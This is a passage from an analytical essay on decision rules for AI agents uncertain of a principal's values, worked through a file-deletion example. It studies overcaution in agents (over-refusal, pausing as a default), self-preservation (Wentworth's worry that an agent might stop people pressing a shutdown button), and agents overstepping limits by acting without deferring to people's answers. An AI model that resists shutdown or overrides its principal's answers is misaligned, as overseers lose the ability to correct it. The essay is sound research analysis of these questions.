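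Under complete ignorance, an agent that follows inertia keeps whichever of these the designer calls the status quo. The designer can make a maxmin agent do the same by choosing the zero point. If she scores her usual practice, archiving, as 0 under both hypotheses and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, Delete and Leave each have a worst case of −5, so a maxmin agent archives the files.

A robot arm holding a heavy load, or a car in moving traffic, can cause harm by doing nothing. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that an uncertain system should do nothing only where that is safe, and should otherwise choose a clearly permissible option or ask people for help. They would have systems block any plan whose risk of violating someone's rights exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be above zero because nearly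 every action carries some risk, so a system that tolerated none could do almost nothing. For comparison, they calculate that American society tolerates about 1.3 road deaths a year for every 10,000 registered vehicles.

The principal chose her usual practice, so using it as the baseline is unlikely to be a disaster by her own standards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot worked best with a similar zero point. But a baseline taken from her behavior also reflects what she has neglected. For example, if she has wanted a tidy disk for ten years but never tidied it, the baseline is to leave the files alone.

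### Minimizing the greatest regret

Minimax regret compares options with each other instead of with a baseline. An option's regret under a hypothesis is the best payoff available under that hypothesis minus the option's own payoff. The rule, which Savage described without endorsing, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret under T | Regret under K | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
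| Delete | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Archive | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Leave | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The assistant archives the files even under complete ignorance, because a missed benefit of 10 counts as a loss of 10 under the rule. If *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7, the assistant can calculate each option's expected regret at every credence in that range and compare the highest values. These are 4.2 for Delete, 3.8 for Archive and 7 for Leave, so it still archives the files. The choice of zero point doesn't affect regret, since adding a constant to every payoff under one hypothesis raises the best payoff and each option's payoff equally. The rule can still lead to inaction. If archiving were impossible and deletion would destroy records worth 600 to a principal who wanted them, the maximum regret would be 600 for Delete and 10 for Leave.

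*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) gives an example in which a delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down a flight of stairs. Either one cupcake is broken, which the client will accept, or ten are, which the client won't. Continuing is worth 10,000 in the first case and −10,000 in the second. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 in both. Opening the box to check reduces the payoff by 4,999 but lets the robot choose correctly between continuing and going back, so checking is worth 5,001 in the first case and −4,999 in the second. Under maxmin, the robot goes back. Under minimax regret, it checks, because the maximum regret is 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for each of the other options.

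The example also shows the rule's main weakness, which is that adding a third option can reverse the order of the other two. Suppose the robot gains an option worth 20,000 if one cupcake is broken and −20,000 if ten are. The maximum regret of checking rises to 14,999, while that of continuing stays at 10,000. The robot now continues without checking, even though the rule doesn't select the new option, whose maximum regret is 20,000. Expected value and maxmin never produce such reversals.

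The same thing can happen with the files. Suppose the assistant learns that it could also wipe the recent files, which is worth 12 under T and −20 under K. Archive's maximum regret rises from 5 to 7, while Delete's stays at 6, so the assistant now deletes the old files instead of archiving them. It switches because it learned of a more drastic option that it won't take. This is a serious problem for an agent that searches for new options, since each extreme option it finds can change how it ranks the moderate ones.

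Halpern and Leung also propose a version that updates on evidence. It gives each probability assignment a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies the assignment's expected regret by that weight, and then takes the largest result. An assignment that made the evidence less likely gets a lower weight. Applied to the files under complete ignorance, one emptied folder (with β = 0.1) lowers the weight on K to about 0.48 and leaves the weight on T at 1. Delete's largest weighted regret falls to 2.9, while Archive's stays at 5, so the assistant deletes the files. Under maxmin, updating every credence separately on the same evidence would not have changed the choice. The weighted rule seems too quick to justify deletion on the evidence of one folder.

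*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) tested minimax regret against maxmin for an agent unsure of the reward function. A *Markov decision process* is a model in which an agent moves between states, and each action in each state has a reward and a set of possible next states. The agent knew only an upper and a lower bound on each reward, and could narrow these bounds by asking a simulated user whether a particular reward was at least some amount.

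The first experiment used 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. The best version of the regret method asked about rewards that mattered either to its current plan or to the alternative that could outperform it by the most. On average, it needed fewer than 100 questions to find a provably optimal plan and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. About two thirds of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the bounds, remained at the end. Minimax regret plans also did much better than maxmin plans when scored by the true rewards.

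More surprisingly, after the first few questions the regret method also had the better worst case, which is what maxmin is meant to maximize. Its questions were more useful, so the agent learned more about the rewards that could hurt it. A second problem, dividing computing resources between two servers, had 900 state-action pairs. Minimax regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, when the agent had asked about only 12% of the pairs. With maxmin it asked about 68% of them and did worse.

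These are good results for minimax regret, but the simulated users always answered correctly, and part of the advantage came from better questions rather than from the rule for choosing. Exact calculation was practical only for small problems, so Regan and Boutilier used an approximation for the servers. The experiments also didn't add new options partway through, which is where the rule is weakest.

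### Averaging the worst tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, look for a compromise between expected value and maxmin. Their method, BROIL, starts with a probability distribution over reward functions. It scores a plan by

$$\lambda\times(\text{expected value})+(1-\lambda)\times(\text{average of the worst tail})$$

The tail is a fixed share of the distribution, such as the 5% of cases where the plan does worst. At λ = 1 the agent maximizes expected value, and at λ = 0 it considers only the tail.

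In the file example with *p* = 0.6, the worst 5% of cases for Delete and Archive all fall under K, so Delete scores 9.6λ − 6 and Archive scores 3.6λ − 1. The assistant leaves the files alone if λ is below about 0.28, deletes them if it is above about 0.83, and archives them in between. If the credence in K falls to 0.01, T is true in most of the worst 5% of cases. Delete's tail average is then 6.8 and Archive's is 3.8, so the assistant deletes the files at every λ. Under maxmin, it would still leave them alone if it considered both hypotheses possible. BROIL avoids this inaction because a hypothesis gradually loses influence as it becomes less probable, but, like Hahami and colleagues' formula, it needs a single probability distribution to start from.

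One of Brown and colleagues' tests involves a factory whose machines wear out. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very costly, especially with an old machine. They drew 2,000 possible reward functions and used a tail of 1%. At λ = 1, where the agent maximizes expected value, it never replaced anything. As λ fell it began to replace parts some of the time, and at λ = 0 it always did so for the oldest machines. An agent that guards against bad outcomes does nothing only when that looks safe, and here it didn't, so caution about the reward function led the agent to act.

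In another test, the agent watched someone cross a grid while avoiding red squares. It then had to find the exit from a part of the grid that the demonstration hadn't covered, without knowing how bad the red squares were. A maxmin method called LPAL always avoided the red squares, but it sometimes took a long time to leave because it was also designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of square. One version of BROIL, which scores the agent by how much better it does than the demonstrator, avoided the red squares when λ was low and took a shortcut through them when λ was higher.

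Brown and colleagues report that BROIL beat LPAL on expected value and in the worst tail of outcomes. The comparison was biased toward BROIL, because it used the same distribution of reward functions that BROIL had optimized for. LPAL's wandering also came partly from matching the demonstrator, so not all of it is evidence against maxmin. Javed and colleagues later extended BROIL to problems with continuous movements and unknown dynamics, which the original version couldn't handle.

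### Handing over to a mentor

An uncertain agent can let someone else choose instead of doing nothing. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that does this. At any time, the agent can ask a *mentor*, either a person or a program already known to be safe, to select an action. The agent can observe its rewards but doesn't know how its environment works, so it assigns a probability to each of many world-models and updates these probabilities as it learns.

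A parameter β, unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann model, sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. An agent with β = 0.95 can ignore unlikely models whose combined probability is just under 5%.

The agent decides whether to hand over to the mentor by sampling one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities. It then calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0. Rewards here run from 0 to 1, so a value of 0 means the worst possible future, whereas in the file example it means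 that nothing changes.

Cohen and Hutter prove three main results:

- In the long run, the agent's pessimistic plan earns at least as much reward as the mentor's behavior would.
- The probability that the agent hands over to the mentor approaches zero.
- If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that hasn't happened before. The designers don't have to know which event they are worried about or be able to describe it.

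The proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's actual behavior is among its models of the mentor, and that the rewards it receives never fall below some positive amount. The result about new events also requires that, for each event, the agent have a world-model that matches the truth until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can favor the true model over this one. If β is high enough, this model stays in the worst-case set and makes causing the event look worthless, so the agent chooses something else or calls the mentor.

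The probability that the agent respects the precedent for its whole lifetime is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

where *w* is the starting probability of the true world-model, and *c* is the starting probability of the model that predicts disaster, divided by *w*. Suppose *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001. A 99% guarantee then requires β to be at least 0.9999999. If the agent first watches the mentor long enough to raise *w* to 0.5, β can be 0.999995. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the guarantee needs extreme pessimism, which is likely to mean many calls to the mentor early on.

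The agent does more than imitate its mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. The agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time, however high β is. Because sending no command is one of the agent's actions, the result about new events also covers omissions. If the principal's disk has never overflowed, an agent that lets it overflow breaks a precedent just as much as one that deletes her files.

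But the agent avoids causing unprecedented events, good or bad, and the results don't show how long the learning takes. Cohen and Hutter don't offer a practical algorithm for complex environments. Their agent is pessimistic about how the world works, not about what the principal values. The cutoff at β would be abrupt if applied directly to value hypotheses. With β = 0.95 and a credence of 0.97 in T, the assistant would consider only T and delete the files. With a credence of 0.94, it would also have to consider K, and the worst case would rule out deletion.

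A practical agent also has to decide how soon to hand over. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent keeps choosing between going on and stopping. If it goes on, it may find out whether it needs help, but it may also do something irreversible first. So it may need to hand over early in a task, when a mistake would spoil everything that follows, even if it would be more uncertain later.

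### When doing nothing is the right answer

Doing nothing is only one of the six responses to unranked options that Eckersley lists, but it can be better than the file example implies. The example scores Leave as if the files would stay forever. A principal who wants a tidy disk may notice them next week and tell the assistant to delete them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she does, and that the delay lowers the value of deletion by 1. Leave is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 under T and still 0 under K, which makes it better than archiving under both hypotheses. Even minimax regret now picks Leave, with a maximum regret of 1.9.

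The argument depends on whether anyone is paying attention. With the same loss from delay, Leave is at least as good as Archive under both hypotheses if the chance that she notices is about 56% or more. A chance that high seems likely for files on a computer she uses every day, and much less likely for a server nobody has logged into for a year. The argument also fails if the harm happens before anyone can step in.

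*Designing for Doubt* (2026) defends pausing on different grounds. It accepts that refusing legitimate requests is a failure, but argues that a benchmark of safe requests can't show how often an agent goes ahead when it should have stopped. If researchers count only unnecessary refusals, an agent that never pauses gets a perfect score. The objection is right, and tests that count only harmful actions have the same flaw, because an agent that never acts gets a perfect score on them.

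Recent benchmarks try to count both errors, abstaining too much and abstaining too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which calls excessive abstention "equally problematic", uses a paired design to measure both in language-model agents that use tools. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests such agents on long tasks and separates justified refusals from unnecessary ones. It first checks the agent's behavior against fixed rules about policy and authorization, then asks a language model to judge the cases these rules can't settle. This works best where someone has written down what the agent may do. An assistant that is unsure what its principal values has no such document, and a judge would also have to guess the principal's wishes.

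None of this shows that current agents are generally too reluctant to act. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal isn't a safe default, because it "strands the user", but it also cites a finding that when models misjudge how much authority to use, they tend to take too much, and that they abstain in fewer than 1.5% of cases. Language models do refuse many harmless questions in conversation, but that is a different failure. The agents tested don't explicitly follow maxmin or inertia, so the benchmarks can't show how an agent built on those rules would behave. For now, the case that the rules are too cautious rests mainly on mathematics and small simulations.

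User complaints would be weak evidence that an agent is too cautious. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) finds that people may prefer an answer to a refusal even when the answer is less reliable, and concludes that dissatisfaction alone isn't enough reason to relax a refusal policy. Someone whose assistant keeps leaving her files alone will probably be annoyed, whether or not it was right to hesitate.

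A better test would be to find out what each principal had wanted in the cases where the assistant did nothing. Suppose there were 100 such cases, with the original payoffs. If 40 principals wanted a tidy disk, archiving would have gained 40 × 5 and lost 60 × 1, a net gain of 140, and the assistant was too cautious. If only 10 did, archiving would have produced a net loss of 40, and the assistant was right to leave the files. Archiving breaks even when one in six principals wanted a tidy disk, which is also the threshold for *p*. Adding the payoffs assumes that a unit of value is the same size for everyone, and someone who cares most about the worst-off principal could reject the total as a standard. Researchers would also have to count any harm done while the assistant waited.

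Results like these would also be evidence about the next principal. If they indicate a chance between 0.3 and 0.5 that she wants a tidy disk, an assistant following either maxmin or inertia would archive her files. If the assistant still does nothing, its credence set is too wide for the evidence, and the designer should correct the set before replacing the rule.

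## Asking, learning and choosing in sequence

Asking the principal is often the quickest way to narrow a credence set. Suppose the assistant can ask her whether she wants the old files deleted. She answers truthfully, and the interruption subtracts 0.5 from the value of the result. If she wants a tidy disk, the assistant deletes the files and the value is 9.5. If she wants everything kept, it leaves them alone and the value is −0.5. The expected value of Ask is 10*p* − 0.5, where *p* is the probability that she wants a tidy disk.

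With *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, Ask is worth between 2.5 and 6.5. At every credence in that range, it is better than Delete by at least 1.3, Archive by at least 1.7, and Leave by at least 2.5. Every rule therefore selects Ask, and the rules disagree only under complete ignorance.

| Rule | Complete ignorance | *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Leave | Ask |
| Inertia, with Leave as the status quo | Leave | Ask |
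| Maximality | Delete, Ask or Leave | Ask |
| Alpha-maxmin | Delete if α is below 1/12, Ask from there to 0.95, Leave above 0.95 | Ask |
| Minimax regret | Ask | Ask |

Under maxmin, the assistant doesn't ask, because asking might leave the principal 0.5 worse off, while Leave guarantees 0. It would refuse to ask even if the possible loss were a hundredth as large. This is hard to defend as caution, because a truthful answer rules out any mistake about the files, and asking risks only a moment of her time. The refusal also depends on where the designer sets the zero point for payoffs under K. If the designer adds 6 to each of them, the worst case is 5.5 for Ask and 0 for Leave, so the assistant asks.

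A little evidence is enough to change the result. Ask beats Leave once the lowest credence in T is above 0.05, whereas archiving without asking requires a lowest credence above 1/6. An assistant whose lowest credence is 0.1 does nothing if it can't ask, but under both maxmin and inertia it asks if it can. An assistant whose lowest credence starts at 0.01 needs to see the principal empty three folders before it asks and five before it archives.

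With some evidence, maxmin can favor questions that other rules make optional. Suppose the interruption lowers the payoff by 2 and *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7. Delete is now better than Ask by 0.2 at *p* = 0.7, so maximality permits the assistant to delete the files without asking. Under maxmin the assistant still asks, because Ask has a lower expectation of 1, compared with 0.8 for Archive.

### Why free information never hurts an expected-value agent

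In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximizes expected value never expects to do worse by hearing free information before it chooses. Let *s* be a possible answer and P(*s*) the agent's probability of hearing it. Then

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid s]\;\ge\;\max_a E[u(a)]$$

The left side is the value of choosing after the answer, and the right side is the value of choosing now. To see why the inequality holds, suppose Delete is the best option now. The agent can still delete the files after any answer, and the value of doing so, averaged over the answers, is the same as before. It can therefore do as well as choosing now by ignoring the answer, and it does better if some answer makes another option preferable. The off-switch theorem uses similar reasoning for a robot that waits for a human's decision.

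Neth examines the theorem's assumptions. "Free" means that the question changes only the agent's credences. But a proposal to book a hotel might change what the user wants, and an agent could then have a reason to steer her toward wishes that are easier to satisfy. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is intractable in general, so real agents can only approximate it, and a sufficiently advanced agent would presumably know this. According to Neth, if there is any positive probability that the agent will update wrongly, there is some decision for which it should refuse free information.

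In the file example, this takes a fairly large error. At *p* = 0.6, deleting immediately is worth 3.6. If the assistant thinks it has a 30% chance of recording a truthful answer backwards and then trusting the record, asking a free question is worth only 3.48.

### When any answer makes the odds less clear

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent has a single probability assignment. Information can leave an agent with a credence set worse off, even if the agent updates perfectly and asking the question uses no resources.

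Suppose the assistant can compress a folder of videos. This is worth 2 if the principal would want it and −1 if she wouldn't, and extensive records show that exactly half of principals like her want it. Compressing therefore has an expected value of 0.5 with no ambiguity, so every rule ranks it above doing nothing.

Before acting, the assistant can ask one of her colleagues what she would want. Whatever she wants, he answers correctly with some probability *q*. The assistant knows only that *q* is between 0.1 and 0.9, because he may know her habits well or may have her confused with someone else. If he says yes, the chance that she wants the videos compressed becomes *q*. If he says no, it becomes 1 − *q*. After either answer, the assistant knows only that this chance is between 0.1 and 0.9. The credence range widens whatever the agent learns, which statisticians call *dilation*.

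The expected value of compressing now ranges from −0.7 to 1.7. Under maxmin and inertia, the assistant drops the plan whichever answer the colleague gives, so hearing the answer turns an option worth 0.5 into a certain 0. If the assistant can foresee this, it will prefer not to hear the answer and would give up anything less than 0.5 to avoid hearing it. Under alpha-maxmin, compressing scores 1.7 − 2.4α, so the assistant keeps the plan if α is below 17/24, or about 0.71.

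The trouble comes from evaluating each answer at a different worst case. After a yes, the assistant assumes that the colleague is nearly always wrong (*q* = 0.1), and after a no it assumes that he is nearly always right (*q* = 0.9), though both can't be true. Before he speaks, any single value of *q* applies to both answers, and the gains under one offset the losses under the other. The proof of Good's theorem fails here because the value of compressing, averaged over the answers, equals its earlier value at each *q*, but the average of the two *worst* values is lower.

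An expected-value assistant doesn't have this problem. If its average estimate of *q* is 0.5, it ignores the colleague and compresses the videos. If its estimate is 0.8, it compresses them only if the colleague says yes, a plan worth 0.7.

Agents with credence sets can still benefit from asking questions, despite the risk of dilation. A truthful answer from the principal does the opposite of dilation, because it reduces *p* to 0 or 1. The colleague would also be useful if the assistant knew that he was right at least 80% of the time. Under maxmin it would then follow his advice, with an expected value of at least 0.7. Asking is most dangerous when the agent can't tell whether an answer counts for or against an option, so a designer has good reason to check an informant's reliability before letting a cautious agent consult him.

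### Whether uncertainty guarantees deference

Neth gives two reasons why being unsure what people want might not make a machine submit to human control. The first is that agents may not value learning. Good's theorem can fail for agents with imprecise credences, and also for agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes when the odds are known. An agent of the second kind worries that misleading evidence might lead it away from the right option.

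One reply is that developers should not build such agents if they make deference unreliable. Neth grants that this is reasonable but thinks it has a significant drawback, because many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want machines that act for them to be the same. The file example suggests that the drawback could be small. An assistant with a credence range of 0.3 to 0.7 asks under every rule, and ambiguity interferes with asking only when the assistant knows almost nothing or can't interpret the answer.

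Neth's second reason, that people's answers can mislead, applies even to an agent that maximizes expected value. A microphone may garble a word, and people sometimes lie about what they want or deceive themselves. In the example of Alice's hotel, an assistant that is already confident she will like it gains only 0.5 by asking. If the chance that her answer is reversed is more than about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking.

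Good's theorem still holds here, because the assistant can hear an answer without deferring to it. If the assistant defers, it gives up the option of booking after Alice refuses. At an error rate of 2%, booking is still worth about 2.8 after a refusal, because the assistant was so confident she would like the hotel that it suspects a mistake. It would therefore be willing to hear her answer and book anyway, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

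The highest error rate at which deferring is still worthwhile depends on the agent's confidence and the stakes. Suppose the assistant can ask for free whether to delete the files. At *p* = 0.6, it prefers to propose deletion and accept the answer unless the error rate is above 29%. The limit falls to about 3% at *p* = 0.95 and 0.3% at *p* = 0.995. But if the files are irreplaceable and deleting them is worth −600 under K, the limit at *p* = 0.995 rises to 23%. So an agent that recognizes a possible disaster has a strong reason to defer even when it thinks the disaster is unlikely.

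This partly answers Neth's most alarming example, which he takes from Stuart Russell. In it, a machine is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and goes ahead without asking. The machine would ask if it gave even a small probability to people hating an orange sky, and a large enough loss to that outcome. However, someone has to give the machine that prior, which brings back the problem of choosing one.

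Several other replies try to save the guarantee:

- Designers could program the agent to assume that people always answer truthfully. Neth objects that it would then be bad at tasks that require an accurate model of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. A false model of human psychology can also cause failures of deference.
- Perhaps an agent *shouldn't* defer to someone who is likely to be wrong. Neth accepts this for an agent with a reasonable prior. But an agent with a strange prior reasons in the same way, and from outside its refusal to defer can look terrible.
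- Failures might be rare. Neth answers that one irreversible action could be catastrophic, and that misleading answers are common enough that nobody should assume failures are rare.

Benavoli and colleagues model the assistance game as a signalling game, in which a person with private information sends a message to someone without it. In the variants they study, the person has no incentive to lie. This makes sense when the machine's only objective is to satisfy her preferences, since a lie would make it serve her less well. The result is less reassuring if she is deceiving herself, or if several principals each want the machine to favour their own preferences.

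Neth seems right that uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference, but his argument doesn't establish how often agents would fail to defer. In the file example, an expected-value assistant stops deferring only when it is very confident or thinks the principal is quite unreliable, so the practical problem is mainly overconfidence.

### Trading in a circle

Agents with incomplete preferences face a further problem when they make several choices in a row. Suppose the assistant can't ask, *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7, and there is a new option, Slow Delete, which deletes the files but ties up the computer overnight. Slow Delete is worth 9.5 under T and −6.5 under K, 0.5 less than Delete in both cases. Neither Delete nor Slow Delete ranks above or below Archive.

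The assistant is about to delete the files when it gets the chance to archive them instead. It can't rank the two, so maximality permits the swap. It can then replace archiving with slow deletion, which maximality also permits. The assistant ends up with Slow Delete when it could have kept Delete, which is better whatever the principal wants. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have had. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay by Elliott Thornley, traces this version to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

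Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe a version that repeats. An assistant with Slow Delete would pay 0.1 to switch to Delete, since the improvement is worth 0.5. It could then swap Delete for Archive and Archive for Slow Delete, which would leave it where it began but 0.1 poorer, and pay another 0.1 to start again.

One defense is inertia. The assistant refuses to swap Delete for Archive because archiving isn't unanimously better, so the series never starts. But if it starts with Slow Delete and can reach Delete only through Archive, inertia also makes it refuse the first swap, and it never gets the better option. To avoid this, it has to compare whole plans, since going through Archive to Delete is unanimously better than keeping Slow Delete.

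Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. An assistant that gave up Delete for Archive would then refuse Slow Delete, which it ranks below Delete. He shows that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. If it doesn't know which offers are coming, a bad result may be due to that ignorance rather than a defect in its preferences.

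Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, objects to looking back in this way. He thinks only the options still open should guide a choice. Once the assistant has swapped Delete for Archive, Delete is no longer available, and he compares caring about it to caring about a sunk cost. He agrees that the simple pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the agent may stop at Archive. He uses his principle to construct another pump, in which the agent is required to take every step that makes it worse off.

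In a version with the files, the assistant is about to delete them and knows it will get up to four offers. The series ends if it accepts one.

1. Delete the files and pay 0.5.
2. Delete the files and pay 1.
3. Archive the files for free.
4. Archive the files and pay 0.5.

If it refuses all four, it deletes the files for free. Gustafsson's argument works backward from the last offer and assumes that the agent avoids any risk of a worse result when it has no chance of a better one:

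- At the fourth offer, the assistant can't rank paid archiving against free deletion, so it might choose either.
- At the third, refusing could lead to paid archiving, which is worse than free archiving, and couldn't lead to anything the assistant ranks higher. It would accept.
- At the second, the real choice is therefore between paying 1 to delete the files and archiving them for free. It can't rank these, so it might choose either.
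- At the first, refusing could lead to paying 1 to delete the files, and couldn't lead to anything it ranks above paying 0.5 to delete them. So it pays 0.5 for what it could have had for free.

Thornley's policy prevents this. An assistant that had refused free archiving would never accept paid archiving, and one that had refused to pay 0.5 for deletion would never pay 1. Refusing the first offer could then lead only to free archiving or free deletion, so the assistant would have no reason to pay.

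The disagreement is partly about the argument's purpose. Gustafsson wants to know what rationality requires of any chooser, and it is odd for a rational choice to depend on an option that no longer exists. But a principal mainly cares whether her assistant wastes her money. For a machine, this seems a small oddity to accept, because a record of refused options takes little storage and affects only choices that the assistant's preferences would otherwise leave open.

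### Planning with incomplete preferences

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a 2023 article by Sami Petersen, develops this kind of defense into a general rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each choice, the agent discards every available plan that is worse than another, along with any that is exactly as good as a discarded one. It may then follow any remaining plan that wasn't worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage. In the simple pump, the assistant may end with Delete or Archive, but not with Slow Delete, because keeping Delete was better from the start.

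Petersen proves that agents following this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain about events. The result holds for agents that predict their own later choices. It also holds for agents that make a new plan at each step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the rule as a formal version of Thornley's reply to Gustafsson.

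The proofs assume precise beliefs, so the gaps in the agent's preferences come from a set of utility functions. That assumption fits an assistant that knows the facts but is unsure which values the principal holds. It doesn't fit an assistant whose range of credences widens when it hears an answer, so the result doesn't let us dismiss the problem with the colleague.

### Do capable agents have to maximize expected utility?

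Money pumps matter in AI safety because they bear on whether advanced agents will maximize expected utility. Many writers have claimed that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue *dominated strategies*, which are worse than some alternative in one respect the agent cares about and better in none. Advanced agents would presumably avoid such strategies, so they would be expected-utility maximizers. Writers who accept this argument often add that such agents would acquire resources and resist being shut down. If the coherence argument is sound, designers can't expect to keep an advanced agent's preferences incomplete.

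In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley examines the theorems people cite for the claim and finds that none supports it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. Savage's theorem has the same form, and neither theorem mentions dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's credences, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

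That leaves money-pump arguments such as Gustafsson's, which depend on premises that one can reject. His arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so if the argument for completeness fails, they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences. One could produce a theorem by adding the premise that an agent always accepts a swap between options it can't rank, but an agent following Thornley's policy sometimes refuses such swaps.

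Thornley is right about the theorems, but this doesn't settle what advanced agents will be like. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect pressure toward agents that consistently pursue certain outcomes. Such pressure doesn't require a theorem, since training might remove gaps in an agent's preferences even if the agent could have kept them without loss.

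Complete preferences do not guarantee that an agent will choose coherently in practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. An agent with one of these utility functions has to approximate.

### Acting as if the gaps were filled

John Wentworth and David Lorell object that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. Such an agent is like a committee in which every member has a veto. In the file example under complete ignorance, one member cares only about payoffs under T and the other only about payoffs under K. Suppose the assistant starts with Slow Delete and can reach Delete only through Archive. The T member vetoes the swap to Archive, and the K member vetoes the swap from Archive to Delete. If each agrees to give up one veto, the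 assistant reaches Delete, which both prefer to Slow Delete. But it now behaves as if it ranked Delete above Archive and Archive above Slow Delete, so it has completed its preferences among the three.

An agent that compares whole plans can make the same gain without filling the gaps in its preferences. It takes the route through Archive because that route leads to a better outcome, and it still has no preference between Delete and Archive when it chooses between them on another occasion. The committee argument therefore works best against agents that judge each swap separately or don't know which swaps are coming.

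Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences favoring that plan. Petersen calls the loss of preference gaps through repeated choice "trammelling". In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth also objected that the rule moves all the trammelling to the start.

Petersen's article contains part of an answer, in the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. In his reply to Wentworth, Petersen adds that a single choice doesn't reveal a strict preference, because the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. An assistant offered Delete, Slow Delete and Archive might pick Archive one day and Delete the next. This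 doesn't mean it is indifferent between Archive and Delete, because it might pick Slow Delete if the only other option were Archive, and an indifferent assistant would never do that.

The reply convincingly explains what the agent prefers, but Wentworth is more concerned with what it does. In the shutdown problem, designers want an agent that never spends resources to influence whether someone presses the button. Wentworth worries that if the agent's first arbitrary choice is a plan in which the button stays unpressed, it will then prevent people from pressing it. Petersen agrees that his rule isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown. He relies on other conditions in Thornley's proposal, and says he has not yet worked out how an agent that satisfied all of them would behave.

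The objection is weaker for an assistant that is unsure of its principal's values. If it can't rank Delete and Archive and happens to choose Archive, it does no harm by sticking with that choice. But it must be willing to drop the plan when she tells it something new.

Gaps can also disappear when an agent meets options it had never considered. Suppose the assistant swaps Delete for Archive and is then unexpectedly offered Slow Delete. Because it gave up Delete, which it prefers to Slow Delete, it will always refuse, as if it ranked Archive above Slow Delete. Petersen proves that gaps disappear only if new options appear, and that even then some choices stay open. He divides the options into classes, so that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent's choice always stays open among at least as many options as there are classes. With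 *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, Delete and Slow Delete form one class and Archive and Leave form another, so the choice between Delete and Archive, the best in each, stays open.

The limit holds only if the options can be divided this way, which is often impossible. Adding Ask to the menu is enough to prevent the division, because the assistant can rank Ask against both Delete and Archive but can't rank those two against each other. Adding an option worse than both has the same effect. Petersen's guarantee then no longer applies, though this doesn't show that the gaps would disappear.

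### Why a complete ranking can still reverse a plan

Alpha-maxmin avoids the pump because it gives every option a score. With α = 0.7 and *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, Archive scores 1.52, Delete 0.72 and Slow Delete 0.22. The assistant swaps Delete for Archive and then refuses Slow Delete. As long as its credence set and α stay the same, it accepts no swap that lowers the score, so it can never end up with an option that scores lower than the one it started with.

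But the scores can change when the assistant learns something, as they did for the two assistants that agreed on every choice until the same evidence arrived. With the colleague's answer, this can lead to a sure loss. An assistant with α = 0.8 scores compressing the videos at 0.5 beforehand and at −0.22 after either answer. Suppose it agrees to compress them, hears from the colleague, and then gets an offer to cancel for a fee of 0.2. It pays whichever answer he gave, so it is certain to lose 0.2, when it could have done nothing and lost nothing. Under maxmin it would pay any fee below 0.7.

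If the agent foresees this, it can avoid the fee by refusing to hear the answer. If it can't avoid hearing the answer, it does better to decline at the outset, giving up an option worth 0.5.

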